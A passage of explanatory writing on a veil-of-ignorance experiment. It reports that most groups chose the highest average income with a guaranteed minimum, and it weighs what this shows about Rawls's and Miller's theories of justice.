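The groups nearly always agreed, and about 78 per cent of them chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. About 12 per cent chose the highest average without one. Only about 1 per cent chose Rawls's principle, although the conditions were meant to resemble his.

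This is better evidence than a survey in several respects, because participants had money at stake, had heard one another's arguments and couldn't tell which principle would favour them. It also counts against Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, if students in a laboratory resemble the people he had in mind. They differ in at least one way. Rawls imagined a choice that would fix people's prospects for life, and someone who might be poor for ever has more reason to worry about the minimum than someone who might go home with a few dollars less.

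It is less clear that the groups were agreeing about justice. A selfish student who might end up anywhere in the table has a good reason to choose B. Compared with A, it lowers her average outcome by 4 but raises the worst outcome from 5 to 15. Choosing C instead would lower the average by another 11 and raise the worst outcome by only 3. She would choose between insurance policies in the same way. Rawls would not see this as a problem, because he thought self-interest behind a veil of ignorance leads to fair principles. But the experiment can't show that he was right.

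The menu also left out principles that Miller would expect to matter when some people have earned more than others or need more because of illness or children. Neither was true in the experiment, where the researchers assigned incomes at random. The popular principle is also a compromise between the average and the minimum, so five people who must all agree might settle on it even if few of them thought it ideal.

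Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum set it at different levels. In the table, a minimum of 4 would select A, 12 would select B and 17 would select C. Five people could all accept the principle but disagree about which society it requires, just as the town and the families could agree that nobody should lose a home without fair compensation and still have to work out whether half is enough.
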